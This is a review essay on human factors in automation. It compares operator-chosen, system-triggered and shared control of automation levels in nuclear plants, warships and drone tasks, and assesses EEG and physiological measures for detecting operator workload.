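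Having a choice does not always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but choosing the level of transparency themselves made them no more accurate than having it fixed. The choice was about what information people received, so the result may not apply to choices about who does the work.

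### Nuclear plants

Designers of nuclear plants have mostly let the operator choose the level of automation. O'Hara and Higgins's 2020 report describes the system for normal operations in General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which has three levels. At the manual level, operators decide and act without the system's support. At the semi-automated level, the system monitors the plant and the operators' actions and gives guidance. At the automatic level, it carries out control actions itself but prompts the operator to make any change to a safety system.

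The French utility EdF went further with FITNESS, a prototype control system that ran on a plant simulator. Like supporters of adaptive automation, its designers considered fixed levels a problem because the demands on operators vary. But they gave the decision to the operator, who could choose, for example, how much of a procedure to automate. Pirus, who described the system, summed up the principle as "Entrust the operator with management of the goals". EdF published no empirical evaluation of the design, so FITNESS provides no evidence on whether the principle improved performance.

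O'Hara and Higgins also visited NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, in 2016, before it had completed its design. NuScale intended a crew of at least six operators to run up to twelve reactors from one control room, which requires a great deal of automation. Operators would select automated sequences from a "process library" on a display and start them when they wanted. Starting up a reactor would take several sequences, and the operators would check the result of each before starting the next. NuScale also planned to have them occasionally do some normally automated tasks by hand to maintain their skills.

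Some of the nuclear systems were not purely operator-commanded by the definitions used here, although O'Hara and Higgins conclude that they all were and that other triggers were unlikely in the near term. General Electric's system is a hybrid, because it returns to manual operation by itself if the reactor shuts down suddenly, the turbine trips or another abnormal condition arises. In NuScale's design, the alarm system silences the alarms of a reactor that has tripped, and the large overview display rearranges itself to show what is relevant to the event. NuScale's designers wanted operators to have flexibility and control, but in an emergency, when operators are likely to be busy, both changes happen without a request.

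## The case for dividing the decision

Supporters of hybrid automation would divide the decision between the operator and the system, as General Electric's reactor design does. They accept that software can detect a backlog that a busy operator may miss, and that the operator may know something the software cannot detect. Neither point requires giving the whole decision to one party, because a change in the level of automation has several parts. Someone has to propose it, someone may be able to stop it before it takes effect, and someone may be able to reverse it afterwards.

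### Four ways to divide it

| Arrangement | Who can start a change | Who can stop it beforehand | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The system, by proposing it | The operator | Nothing changes |
| Veto | The system, by announcing it | The operator, within a set time | The change goes ahead |
| Either may act | The system or the operator | Nobody, but the operator can reverse it and his choice prevails | The system's change stands |
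| Rules set in advance | The system, within the operator's rules | The operator, by excluding it before the work starts | The rules decide |

The soldier with the four drones is on the radio to headquarters while eight images need labels. The software has detected the backlog and could start labelling them by itself.

Under consent, the software sends the soldier a message asking whether it should start labelling the images. He no longer has to notice the backlog, but he has to notice the message, remember what automatic labelling involves, and answer while he is talking to headquarters. If he misses the message, the images keep piling up. If he agrees, he knows the software is now doing the labelling.

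Under a veto, the message says that automatic labelling will start in ten seconds unless he stops it. He gets the help without doing anything and has to act only when the software is wrong, but then he has to act quickly. If he has just heard that the vehicles may belong to a friendly convoy and wants to label them himself, he has to break off his radio call within ten seconds. If he misses the countdown, he may go on believing that every image is waiting for him.

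If either the soldier or the software may change the setting, the software starts labelling at once and displays the change. The soldier could also have started it a minute earlier, when he saw the road filling up. But he has to keep track of a setting that the software can also change, and the designer has to decide how long the soldier's choice prevails. If he turns the labelling off while eight images are still waiting, the condition that triggered it still holds, and without a lockout the software would turn it straight back on.

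If the soldier sets rules in advance, the software doesn't ask him anything during the rush. Before the mission, he might specify that it may label trucks by itself once five images are waiting but must leave anything armoured to him. This takes foresight, and he has to remember under pressure what he allowed. He works under his own rules, whereas on the Aegis ships the commander set them for other people. He can also combine his rules with the other arrangements, for example by having the software ask first about some vehicles and act at once on others.

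With only a veto, the person could get the images back without wanting them, as Inagaki's bored driver could with the steering. A designer might therefore let the software take work over unless the person vetoes it, but require the person's consent before it hands work back. The software may then keep labelling long after the rush has ended.

### Suggestions against mandates

*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003), a master's thesis supervised by David Kaber, compared automation that needs the operator's consent with purely adaptive automation. Forty people with no experience of the work did an air traffic control task while also monitoring gauges. The computer used their performance on the gauges to measure workload and determine when to change the division of the main task. In one trial it suggested each change, which took effect only if the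 participant accepted it, and in the other it imposed the change.

Participants also differed in which function the computer automated: gathering information, analysing it, making decisions or carrying out actions. A control group had no automation. Clamann expected mandates to work better for analysis and decision-making, because having to consider a suggestion would interfere most with tasks that already took a lot of thought. He expected suggestions to work better for the other two functions.

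The results supported only half of this. While automation was on, participants did significantly better at the main task if the computer had suggested the automation than if it had imposed it, and Clamann found no evidence that this advantage depended on which function was automated. Participants also did better with automated information gathering than with automated decision-making.

The experiment divided forty people into five groups, about eight per group if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed a difference between functions. The automated periods were also not quite comparable. In the suggestion trials, automation began only when the participant agreed, so participants may have accepted it when it suited them. Allowing that is partly the point of asking, but a complete comparison would also count the times when someone refused or overlooked help they needed.

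*On the Process of Automation Transition in Multitask Human-Machine System* (Hancock, 2007) compared four ways of starting automation of a tracking task. The study used 32 experienced pilots, who also monitored displays and managed fuel. Automation was started by the system, by the pilot, or through one of two intermediate procedures, command by negation and command by initiation, which presumably correspond to veto and consent. Purely system-initiated automation affected tracking differently from the other three. Pilots also reported more fatigue under it, and found the work more demanding when the system controlled the choice. Even a veto may therefore spare operators some of the strain of having a machine decide for them.

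### Working agreements

Dutch naval researchers developed a detailed way of setting rules in advance. A warship's combat management system shows each aircraft and vessel in the area as a "track". For each track, the command team works out what type of craft it is, whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, and how much of a threat it poses. The team may then have to engage it.

De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, explain that dividing this work by task alone was difficult because a task such as identification recurs for every track, so they also divide it by track. The machine can identify some tracks while the officer identifies the rest, and a small shift in workload moves only a few tracks from one to the other.

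The officer and the machine assess the tracks in parallel, and the system stores their conclusions separately. The level of automation depends on what the system does with the machine's conclusions:

- Advice: the officer can look them up.
- Consent: the system also alerts him when they differ from his own.
- Veto: the machine acts on them and alerts him, so that he can intervene.
- System: the machine takes over the task entirely.

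These names describe the machine's authority over a track, not who may change the level. "Consent" has an unusual meaning here because the system only points out disagreements.

A working agreement limits how the level of automation can change. In the version described in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009), the user sets a lower and an upper bound in advance, and the machine can adapt only between them. An officer might allow every level for identifying airliners, but nothing above consent for tracks that could be hostile. When the screen fills up, the machine could take over identifying the airliners while he still decides about every suspect track. The bounds are meant to keep the machine from taking on responsibility he did not intend to give it. A lower bound can also guarantee a minimum of help. If he sets it at consent,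 he will always learn when the machine's assessment differs from his.

Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy tried an adaptive version of the system in simulated missions of about 20 minutes. Some missions involved conventional warfare, and others involved countering smugglers, with a possible terrorist attack. De Greef and Arciszewski report clearly better performance than with a non-adaptive version, and no difference in reported workload or trust. De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx (2010), in *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, put the overall gain in efficiency at 60%, apparently from the same experiment. These results are encouraging because the participants were professionals doing realistic work, though there were only eight of them. Because the comparison was with a version that did not adapt, the results do not show how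 much the working agreements contributed, or whether another way of dividing the decision would have done as well.

### Team design patterns

Designers who want to reuse such a division of authority need a common way to describe it. In *Designing by Degree*, Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) use two kinds of template. A team design pattern sets out the roles of people and machines, what each must be able to do, and the expected advantages and drawbacks. An interaction design pattern describes how they interact in a particular situation, including how authority shifts.

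Their example is a fleet of uncrewed boats doing naval surveillance. They began with two patterns from an eight-level scale. At level 4, "task delegation", the system proposes tasks and the operator selects one. At level 6, "goal delegation", the operator supplies goals, and the system chooses and starts a task before the operator can intervene. Two naval experts tried an interface for each pattern in a scenario with rising time pressure and did not clearly prefer either throughout.

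The researchers then combined the two levels. In the mixed pattern, the system gathers and interprets information largely by itself, but the operator can inspect the unfiltered data. The system proposes ranked actions with reasons, and the operator can overrule the ranking with an action of his own. It carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats clear of each other, without his approval, but needs it for actions that are safety-critical or could escalate a conflict. Before a mission, users can configure these modes and lock critical tasks so that nobody can make them autonomous during the mission. Two other experts reviewed this version.

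In the detailed interaction pattern, however, the system can carry out a "human-approved" action either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out, which reduces the operator's consent to a veto. An operator who is busy on the radio could approve an escalatory action by failing to respond. The lock does not prevent this, because it keeps the task in the mode that has the countdown. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe the pattern as a concept. The opinions of four experts can indicate whether the approach makes sense to people in the field, but not whether it leads to better decisions.

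### Objections and replies

A request for consent interrupts the operator when he is busiest. De Greef and Arciszewski argue that someone who is already overloaded would very likely neglect the extra task of switching the automation. He might neglect a question about it for the same reason. Answering also takes time. Suppose that automatic labelling saves the soldier 20 seconds per minute and that he needs 5 seconds to read and answer a proposal. If he refuses three proposals and accepts a fourth during a one-minute burst, answering them takes all 20 seconds that the labelling would save.

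Supporters of consent can point out that Clamann did not find this harm where he most expected it. With a veto, the operator also does not have to answer when the system is right. A veto did better on speed in the nuclear simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, though the operators there were judging individual actions rather than changes in the level of automation. But under a veto, silence counts as agreement, so it is better suited to changes that do little harm if the operator misses the message.

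Consent may also protect the operator less than it seems to. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants chose which enemy target to attack and with which unit. Their accuracy fell sharply when an aid recommended the wrong choice, but not when a faulty aid gave only information. The drop was larger with an aid that was right 80% of the time than with one that was right 60% of the time, presumably because people had learned to rely on the better aid. Similarly, an operator who has accepted twenty sensible proposals to change the level of automation may accept a bad one just as readily.

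Rules made in advance can fail in unforeseen cases. If no rule covers the situation, the system can ask the operator or leave the level of automation unchanged. A rule that applies when it should not is harder to deal with. Suppose the soldier allowed automatic labelling on the northern road because no friendly vehicles were due there, and then a convoy takes that road to avoid a blocked bridge. All the conditions for automatic labelling are met, so the software has no sign that this is an exception.

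The reply is that an operator does not have to foresee every event if he can say which errors he could not accept. If the soldier has kept the job of checking all armoured vehicles for himself, he will still check the convoy's tanks whichever road they take, although the software may mislabel the trucks. For anything else he has to rely on an override, which helps only if he notices that something is wrong.

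Dividing the decision may also lead the operator to misunderstand who is in control, a drawback that van Tuijn and colleagues list for their mixed pattern. The soldier could leave images for the software just after it has handed the labelling back to him, and then nobody would label them. A clear display of the current mode should help if he looks at it.

### Where the three positions part

The choice among the three positions depends on several factual questions, most of which the case for adaptive automation has already raised. Experiments that compare whole arrangements, such as one by Li and colleagues in 2013 that included a hybrid, may measure the combined effect of several of these:

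- Does changing the level work better than fixing it well? If not, nobody needs to make the decision during use.
- How accurately can a system detect that an operator needs help? If it is often wrong, it should at most propose changes, and even frequent proposals would become a burden.
- What does an unrequested change cost the operator? If the cost is small, asking him first gains little. If he loses track of who is doing what, the system should wait for his consent or leave the change to him.
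- Do operators call for automation when they need it? If they do, and the effort is small, adaptable automation is enough.
- Is it much easier to answer a proposal than to notice the need for one? If an overloaded operator misses the message as easily as he misses the backlog, consent helps him no more than adaptable automation would, and a veto leaves him with what is in practice adaptive automation.

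## Does changing the level of automation beat fixing it well?

Adaptive, adaptable and hybrid automation all assume that changing the level of automation during use helps. The alternative is for a designer to choose one good level and keep it fixed. There is some evidence that changing the level works better than keeping it high all the time, because people who occasionally do the work themselves notice more of the automation's failures. The evidence that changing the level works better than a well-chosen, fixed intermediate level is much weaker, partly because few researchers have compared the two.

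### The case for a fixed level

A fixed level avoids many of the problems described in the previous sections. The system can't misjudge when the operator needs help, because it doesn't have to judge this at all. Nobody has to request a change, answer a proposal or remember the current setting. Operators can practise one way of working, and the designer can test it thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

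Automation fixed at one level can also give more help when there is more to do. If the soldier's software always proposes a label for each vehicle and waits for his approval, it proposes two labels in a minute when two vehicles appear and ten when ten appear.

The main objection rests on a trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found in 2014 when they combined many experiments. Higher automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it weakened situation awareness and made people worse at recovering from failures. Either changing the level or fixing it at an intermediate point can soften this trade-off. At one level on Endsley and Kaber's 1999 scale, the computer lists options, the operator picks one or thinks of another, and the computer carries it out, so the operator still has to understand the situation well enough to decide.

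Which approach is better depends on how much harm automation does when the operator doesn't need it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the soldier is busy for 20 minutes out of 100. Automatic labelling adds 10 points in each busy minute but subtracts some in each quiet one, because he loses track of what is on the ground. An adaptive system turns it on in 80% of the busy minutes and, by mistake, in 20% of the quiet ones.

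| Cost in each quiet minute | Never on | Always on | Adaptive system | Perfect timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 | 40 | 128 | 200 |
| 0.5 points | 0 | 160 | 152 | 200 |

The adaptive system is far better than leaving labelling on all the time if labelling does a lot of harm in quiet minutes, but slightly worse if it does little harm, even before counting the effort of getting used to each switch. An intermediate level might do better still. If it gained 7 points in a busy minute and lost none in a quiet one, it would score 140 and beat the adaptive system in the first row.

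The adaptive system beats "never on" in both rows, including the one where it is worse than leaving the automation on, so a comparison with manual work can't show whether changing the level of automation beats fixing it well. Cosenzo and colleagues found in 2010 that static and adaptive automation both gave better performance and lower workload than manual control. That is good evidence that the automation was useful, but a designer can't tell from it whether to make the automation adaptive.

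### Giving work back for a while

In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether a period of manual work makes people better at supervising automation. Participants in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. One group did the engine task manually for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. In a second group, only participants who had been missing too many failures did so. For everyone else, the task stayed automated throughout. After the automation resumed, the first two groups detected more of its failures than before.

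This is good evidence against leaving high automation on without a break. However, the experiment had no group with an intermediate level of automation, which might also have kept people alert. The first group got its period of manual work at a set time, regardless of performance, so the system did not have to detect who needed it. A designer could get the same benefit by scheduling some manual work, as NuScale planned to do to maintain its operators' skills.

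In an experiment published in 2004, Kaber and Endsley also changed the level on a schedule while participants did a control task and monitored something else. According to Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, performance on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation. For that task, then, choosing the right level mattered more than changing it. The periods of adaptive automation did improve the monitoring, presumably by freeing some attention for it.

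### Help for people who miss changes

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested a system that responded to how well each person was keeping track of the situation instead of following a timetable. Sixteen young adults completed simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets that a drone had found, decided what a ground vehicle should do when it stopped, and answered radio messages. They also had to press the space bar whenever an icon on the map moved. People often miss such changes when their attention is elsewhere, so the researchers used this task to measure situation awareness.

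Software could take over identifying targets. In the static condition, it came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon movements. Once on, it stayed on until the mission ended. Each participant did four missions under each of these conditions and four with no automation.

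| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating after the mission, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive condition was significantly better than the static one for noticing icon movements and for workload, but not for the questions. The paper reports the improvement in noticing movements as 54% in one place and 34% in another, while its averages give 35%.

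This result supports adaptive automation less than it appears to, because adaptation can explain very little of the difference. The software stayed off in only 4 of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, it came on at the same point as in the static condition, with the same kind of announcement. Even if people had noticed every movement in those four missions and done exactly as well as under static automation in the rest, the average would have been about 46%, well short of the observed 57.8%. Parasuraman and colleagues also report that leaving out the participants who did not get the software made no difference to the statistical results. Chance may explain part of the difference, since there were only 16 participants and each half of a mission had only four icon movements.

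The software came on so often because the threshold was high for this task. In an earlier experiment without automation, average accuracy was between 9% and 44% in every condition, so most people were likely to fall below 50%. The level in the static condition also changed halfway through the mission, so it was not static in the sense used here. A fairer test of a fixed level would have had the software on from the start.

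Parasuraman and colleagues argue that adaptive automation also evened out differences between people. In the first set of easier missions, 13 participants got the software and three did not. The 13 had noticed fewer movements in the first half, but the two groups did equally well in the second. Some of this would probably have happened without the software, because a score based on four movements is partly luck. Very low and very high scores both tend to move toward the average the next time.

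In another experiment on supervising robots, published in 2011, De Visser and Parasuraman tested an adaptive aid that responded to task load. Johnson reports that participants rated their workload lower and their trust higher with this aid than with static automation. These ratings matter if people have to work with the system all day, but they don't show that the people and robots did the job better.

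### Four levels in a simulated plant

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory point out in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015) that experiments usually compare adaptable automation with manual or fully automatic control. They also compared it with a fixed intermediate level.

Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant that supplied two customers. They had to keep seven quantities within limits, including tank levels, water temperature and the concentrations of the two products. At the manual level, they operated every valve and pump themselves. At the intermediate level, the system warned them when a quantity was about to go out of range and proposed a remedy, which they could accept or dismiss. With adaptable automation, they could hand sections of the plant over to the system and take them back. At the automatic level, the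 system ran everything and they intervened if it failed.

A first experiment with 101 psychology students found no difference between the intermediate and adaptable arrangements. The students had about an hour, and many lost control of the plant and never regained it. For the second experiment, the researchers simplified the controls and recruited 16 of the laboratory's employees, who each spent about ten hours on it. Before they could begin, the employees had to run the plant manually for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. They then worked at all four levels.

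The table gives the average number of seconds in a minute during which something was out of range. A lower number is better.

| Minute measured | Manual | Intermediate | Adaptable | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a customer's order changed | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| While preparing for the new order | 10.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| After production resumed | 8.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| After a pump fault | 5.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 16.7 |

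Le Blanc and colleagues found that adaptable automation was better than the intermediate level in normal running but worse after faults. They had expected it to be better in both. Operators reported less workload and more spare mental capacity with adaptable automation, and they rated the plant as more stable. But they answered questions about the last few minutes equally accurately at both levels, scoring 5.74 out of 6.

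In every row, the figure for adaptable automation lies between the intermediate and automatic ones. We would expect this if operators handed over a large part of the plant and did not change the setting afterwards. If so, a fixed level somewhat above the intermediate one might have produced much the same results. To find out, researchers would need to record how much of the plant each operator delegated and give a second group the same amount as a fixed setting.

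A designer choosing between adaptable automation and a fixed intermediate level would have to decide how much a fault matters relative to a change of order. Adaptable automation reduced the time out of range by about 6 seconds for each change of order but increased it by about 5 seconds for each fault. Changes of order are normally much more common than faults, so adaptable automation would lead to less total time out of range. But plants have operators largely because of faults, and five seconds out of range may be much more serious during a fault.

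Safety shutdowns followed the same pattern as the times. After a fault, they were nearly twice as frequent with adaptable automation as at the intermediate level (0.11 against 0.06 per fault). This difference is less reliable than it seems, because one participant had 23 shutdowns, roughly half of the total that the rates imply. The report gives averages without significance tests, so some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

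### Help with the wrong task

Adaptive automation can also disappoint because it helps with a task that wasn't the difficult one. In another simulation, 60 undergraduates drove a ground robot along a route, watched its camera view for armed people, and reported icons that appeared, disappeared or moved on a map. The map task was the difficult one. Every six minutes, the researchers made it harder or easier by changing the number of icons, how often they changed, and how many changed at once. About half of the participants had an aid that sounded an alert whenever the map changed, and the rest had one that drove the robot.

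People correctly identified 64% of the changes on the map with the sound on and 44% with it off. The driving aid raised the figure only from 44% to 48%. Driving had not been very demanding, and people who no longer had to drive still had to watch the camera and the map at once. The sound signalled when to look at the map. But it did not make the work feel easier, and people with the sound reported more effort and time pressure than people with the driving aid, perhaps because they now realised how many changes they were missing.

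Each participant used the aid in static sessions, where it was always on, and in adaptive sessions, where it turned on when the map task became harder and off when it became easier. With the sound, people identified 60% of the changes in the static sessions and 50% in the adaptive ones. With the driving aid, the figures were 43% and 41%. They were slightly better at spotting armed people in the adaptive sessions, at 75% against 71%.

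The adaptive sessions were a poor test of adaptation, so the map task results don't show that static automation is better. The researchers delayed each switch by three minutes, to represent the time a system might need to be sure that the operator's state had changed. Because the difficulty changed every six minutes, the aid was on for exactly half of the difficult time and half of the easy time. Random switching would have matched the difficulty just as well. In effect, the study compared having help all the time with having it half the time.

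The same problem affects the results for workload. Heart rate varies less from beat to beat when workload is high. By this measure, the adaptive sessions were less demanding than the static ones for people with the sound and more demanding for people with the driving aid. The researchers attribute this to the sound supporting the kind of attention the map required. That may be right, but the benefit can't have come from help arriving when the task was hard. The results for the two aids do support the simpler advice to find out what is overloading the operator before deciding when to automate it.

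### What the reviews add

The reviews cover many more experiments, but most of them answer a different question. In 2020, O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They also thought it helped operators notice failures and recover from them, although there was little research on this. They count changes made by the operator as adaptive automation too, and some of their evidence compares automation only with manual control, so their conclusion is better evidence that flexible automation beats manual work than that changing the level beats fixing it.

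In *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 articles selected from about 14,000 search results on automation and remote operation. They conclude that adaptive automation can outperform other arrangements, but that the evidence for its advantage over non-adaptive systems is inconsistent. They classify only six of the 14 articles as dealing with static automation. In one of the 14, Chen and colleagues studied people tracking vessels from a simulated submarine and did not find that either adaptive or adaptable automation could maximise performance while preserving situation awareness.

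Saghafian and colleagues also note that most of the research tests automation in normal conditions rather than during breakdowns. This could make changing the level look better than it is. In the Idaho experiment, adaptable automation did better than the intermediate level until a pump failed, so a test without faults would have shown it to be clearly better.

Bernabei and Costantino (2024), in *Adaptive Automation: status of research and future challenge*, reviewed 181 documents to establish what adaptive automation is, why researchers introduced it, who developed the theory, what a system consists of and how manufacturers use it. Their questions did not include whether it works better than static automation. They list many problems with static automation, such as operators losing their skills or no longer knowing what the system is doing. These problems are good reasons to look for an alternative,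 but changing the level of automation could solve them, leave them unsolved or add new ones.

Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies comes closest to a numerical answer. It expresses their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Estimated benefit (g) | 95% confidence interval |
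|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of changing the level. The analysis combines studies that compared system-initiated or user-initiated changes with either static automation or manual work. In the 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the share of icon movements people noticed was 35 percentage points higher in the adaptive condition than with manual work, but only 15 points higher than with static automation. An average that mixes the two kinds of comparison will probably overstate the advantage over a fixed level.

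Readers also cannot check the calculation. Johnson searched two databases and several journals for work published since 2000, found 280 records, read about 50 articles in full and kept 35, but does not list them. The bibliography has only 22 entries, including some books and theoretical papers. It omits two experiments that the text cites as evidence on workload, and it lists Kaber and Endsley's 2004 paper under the wrong title and journal. In the method section, Johnson promises statistics on how much the results varied between studies, but the results section gives none. All three confidence intervals in the table extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate, which is very unlikely if a different set of studies measured each outcome. The effect sizes are therefore too uncertain to use in a design decision.

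According to Johnson, people did the main task faster or more accurately with changing automation in only about half of the individual studies. The others often found no difference because the fixed automation already handled the task well or because the system changed the level at the wrong times. Johnson suggests that changing the level helps most when demands are variable and unpredictable. This fits Rouse's queueing argument, in which a second server matters most when the first is close to saturation. Testing Johnson's suggestion properly would require experiments that vary how much demands fluctuate and compare changing automation with the best fixed level for each pattern of demand.

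## Can a machine read workload from brain and body signals?

An adaptive system that responds to the operator's workload must first measure it. Sensors can record brain and body signals continuously, and many laboratory studies have found that these signals change with workload. Reliably detecting overload from them is much harder, especially when the operator has several tasks at once or wears the sensors again on another day.

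### What each signal records

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp produced by the combined activity of many nerve cells. Near-infrared spectroscopy shines light into the head to measure blood oxygen in the outer brain. The oxygen level changes as an area becomes more active. Mehta and Parasuraman (2013) compare the two methods in *Neuroergonomics*. EEG follows changes within milliseconds, but movement and blinks disturb it. Near-infrared spectroscopy is slower because blood flow takes time to respond, but movement disturbs it less.

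| Signal | What it records | How fast it responds | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical activity of nerve cells | Milliseconds | Blinks, muscle activity |
| Near-infrared spectroscopy | Oxygen in the blood of the outer brain | Several seconds | Other changes in blood flow |
| Heart-rate variability | Differences in the time between heartbeats | Tens of seconds, since it takes many beats to calculate | Exercise, breathing, stress |
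| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | About a second | Light |
| Eye movements | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | A fraction of a second per glance, but longer for a pattern | The layout of the display |

A single reading contains too much noise to measure workload, so even a fast signal may give a slow measure. The system described in *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) calculates its measures of heart rate, breathing, posture and speech over 30 seconds at a time. An eye tracker can measure pupil diameter and how long the eyes rest on one point, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which both indicated workload.

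Researchers can also measure the brain's response to a single event, though this response can reflect one kind of demand and not another. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) reviews research on the P300, a change in voltage that appears about 300 milliseconds or more after a surprising or relevant event. In 1977, Wickens, Isreal and Donchin found that when people counting tones also had to do a tracking task, the P300 to each tone became smaller. Making the tracking harder had little further effect. The usual explanation is that harder tracking takes up capacity for controlling movements, whereas counting tones depends on perception.

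### The engagement index

EEG contains waves of different frequencies. Prinzel and colleagues associate fast beta waves with alert work on a demanding task, slower alpha waves with a less alert state, and still slower theta waves with drowsiness. The engagement index that Pope, Bogart and Bartolome introduced combines all three in one ratio. Bailey and colleagues computed it in these steps:

1. Four electrodes, one on the crown of the head and three further back, record 200 samples per second. The program cuts the recording into stretches of 2.56 seconds.
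2. It discards a stretch if the voltage at any electrode exceeds a threshold by more than 25%, since a blink or movement has probably caused this. The threshold comes from earlier recordings with the person's eyes open and closed.
3. It calculates how much of the signal's power lies in the theta band (4–8 Hz), the alpha band (8–13 Hz) and the beta band (13–22 Hz).
4. It computes 20 × beta / (alpha + theta) over the last 20 seconds and updates the result every 2 seconds. The factor of 20 only changes the scale, so that values usually fall between 2 and 20.
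5. It compares the result with the person's own average from a 20-minute practice session.

Suppose theta accounts for 28% of the power over the last 20 seconds, alpha for 32% and beta for 18%. The index is 20 × 18 / (32 + 28) = 6.0. If the operator averaged 5.5 during practice, he is more engaged now than he was then.

The 20-second window delays this result. Two seconds after an abrupt change in the operator's brain activity, only a tenth of the window contains the new activity, so an index that had been steady at 4.0 has risen to only about 4.2. It passes the baseline of 5.5 after about 16 seconds and reaches 6.0 after 20.

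An index above the baseline does not mean the operator is overloaded. The baseline is an average, so even during practice he was above it much of the time. He may be absorbed in work he can easily manage.

Theta is a more serious problem for the index. Some of the studies that Prinzel and colleagues review found less theta when tasks became harder, which suits a ratio with theta in the denominator. But more recent research often finds that theta at the front of the head increases with difficulty. If the operator in the example works harder and theta rises to 38% while alpha falls to 30% and beta stays the same, his index drops to 5.3 and he appears less engaged than in practice. Placing the electrodes towards the back of the head may reduce this problem, but theta can also rise because someone is drowsy, and not everyone shows that rise.

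### Trained classifiers

Most recent studies replace the fixed ratio with a classifier, a program that learns from examples which patterns go with which level of workload. To calibrate one for the soldier with the four drones, researchers could record his EEG while he labels vehicles at a slow pace and then a fast one. They would cut the recording into segments, often less than two seconds long, and mark each as low or high workload.

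The program then calculates features of each segment, typically the power in several frequency bands at each electrode. With 14 electrodes and three bands, each segment becomes a list of 42 numbers. A support vector machine, one of the most common classifiers, computes a boundary between the lists from slow work and those from fast work, allowing a few to fall on the wrong side. *Block-Wise Domain Adaptation for Workload Prediction from fNIRS Data* explains that a support vector machine's performance depends on the choice of features. A deep neural network can learn features from the signal.

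During a mission, the classifier assigns each new segment to a level or gives it a score, such as a probability of 0.8 that workload is high. The designer decides what score triggers an alarm. Unlike the engagement index, a classifier can learn that, for this soldier, more theta at one electrode indicates more effort, while theta at another is unrelated to effort.

Heard and colleagues use a separate neural network for each component of workload, such as physical or speech workload, and update the estimates every five seconds. Separate estimates could help a system choose the right kind of assistance. If the soldier is overloaded because he is talking on the radio while an alarm sounds, labelling his images may help him less than replacing the alarm with a visual signal.

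### Accuracy on another day or another person

Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, reviewed 83 studies published up to August 2024. In 37% of them, researchers randomly split segments of the EEG recordings between training and testing. Neighbouring seconds of a recording are very similar, so a classifier may be tested on data nearly identical to its training data. Some studies that used this method reported accuracies of 96% to 98% within a session, but such figures are a poor guide to performance the next day.

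The table gives results from the review that avoid this problem. Guessing is right half the time with two levels of workload and a quarter of the time with four, so the last column gives Cohen's kappa, which is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The values assume that all levels were equally common.

| Task | Tested on | Levels | Accuracy | Kappa |
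|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering letters | New people | 4 | 98% | 0.98 |
| Several flight-like tasks | New people | 2 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Several flight-like tasks | A separate session | 4 | 66% | 0.55 |
| Several flight-like tasks | A separate session | 3 (one was rest) | 59% | 0.39 |
| Air traffic management | New people | 4 | 55% | 0.40 |

The memory experiment had only 13 participants, but other classifiers also did well on single tasks. Classifiers did much worse when people had several tasks at once, as pilots and drone operators do. In both studies with four levels of multitasking, the classifier often confused the two highest levels. A system would need to distinguish those levels to tell busy operators from overloaded ones.

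A "separate session" in this research may be another block of the same experiment rather than another day. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) applied a stricter test to a related problem, detecting from passengers' EEG when they perceive danger. Every classifier did worse on recordings from a different day than on recordings from the same session. The best achieved 77% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for each category), and EEGNet, a widely used neural network, achieved 67%.

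To test how well classifiers work on new people, *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) trained them on everyone in a dataset except one person, tested them on that person, and repeated this for each participant. One of its three datasets came from air traffic controllers. The paper argues that classifiers often rely on patterns of brain connectivity peculiar to individuals, and its method is designed to reduce this reliance. The method improved the classification score by an average of 5.15% over earlier methods, a useful but modest gain.

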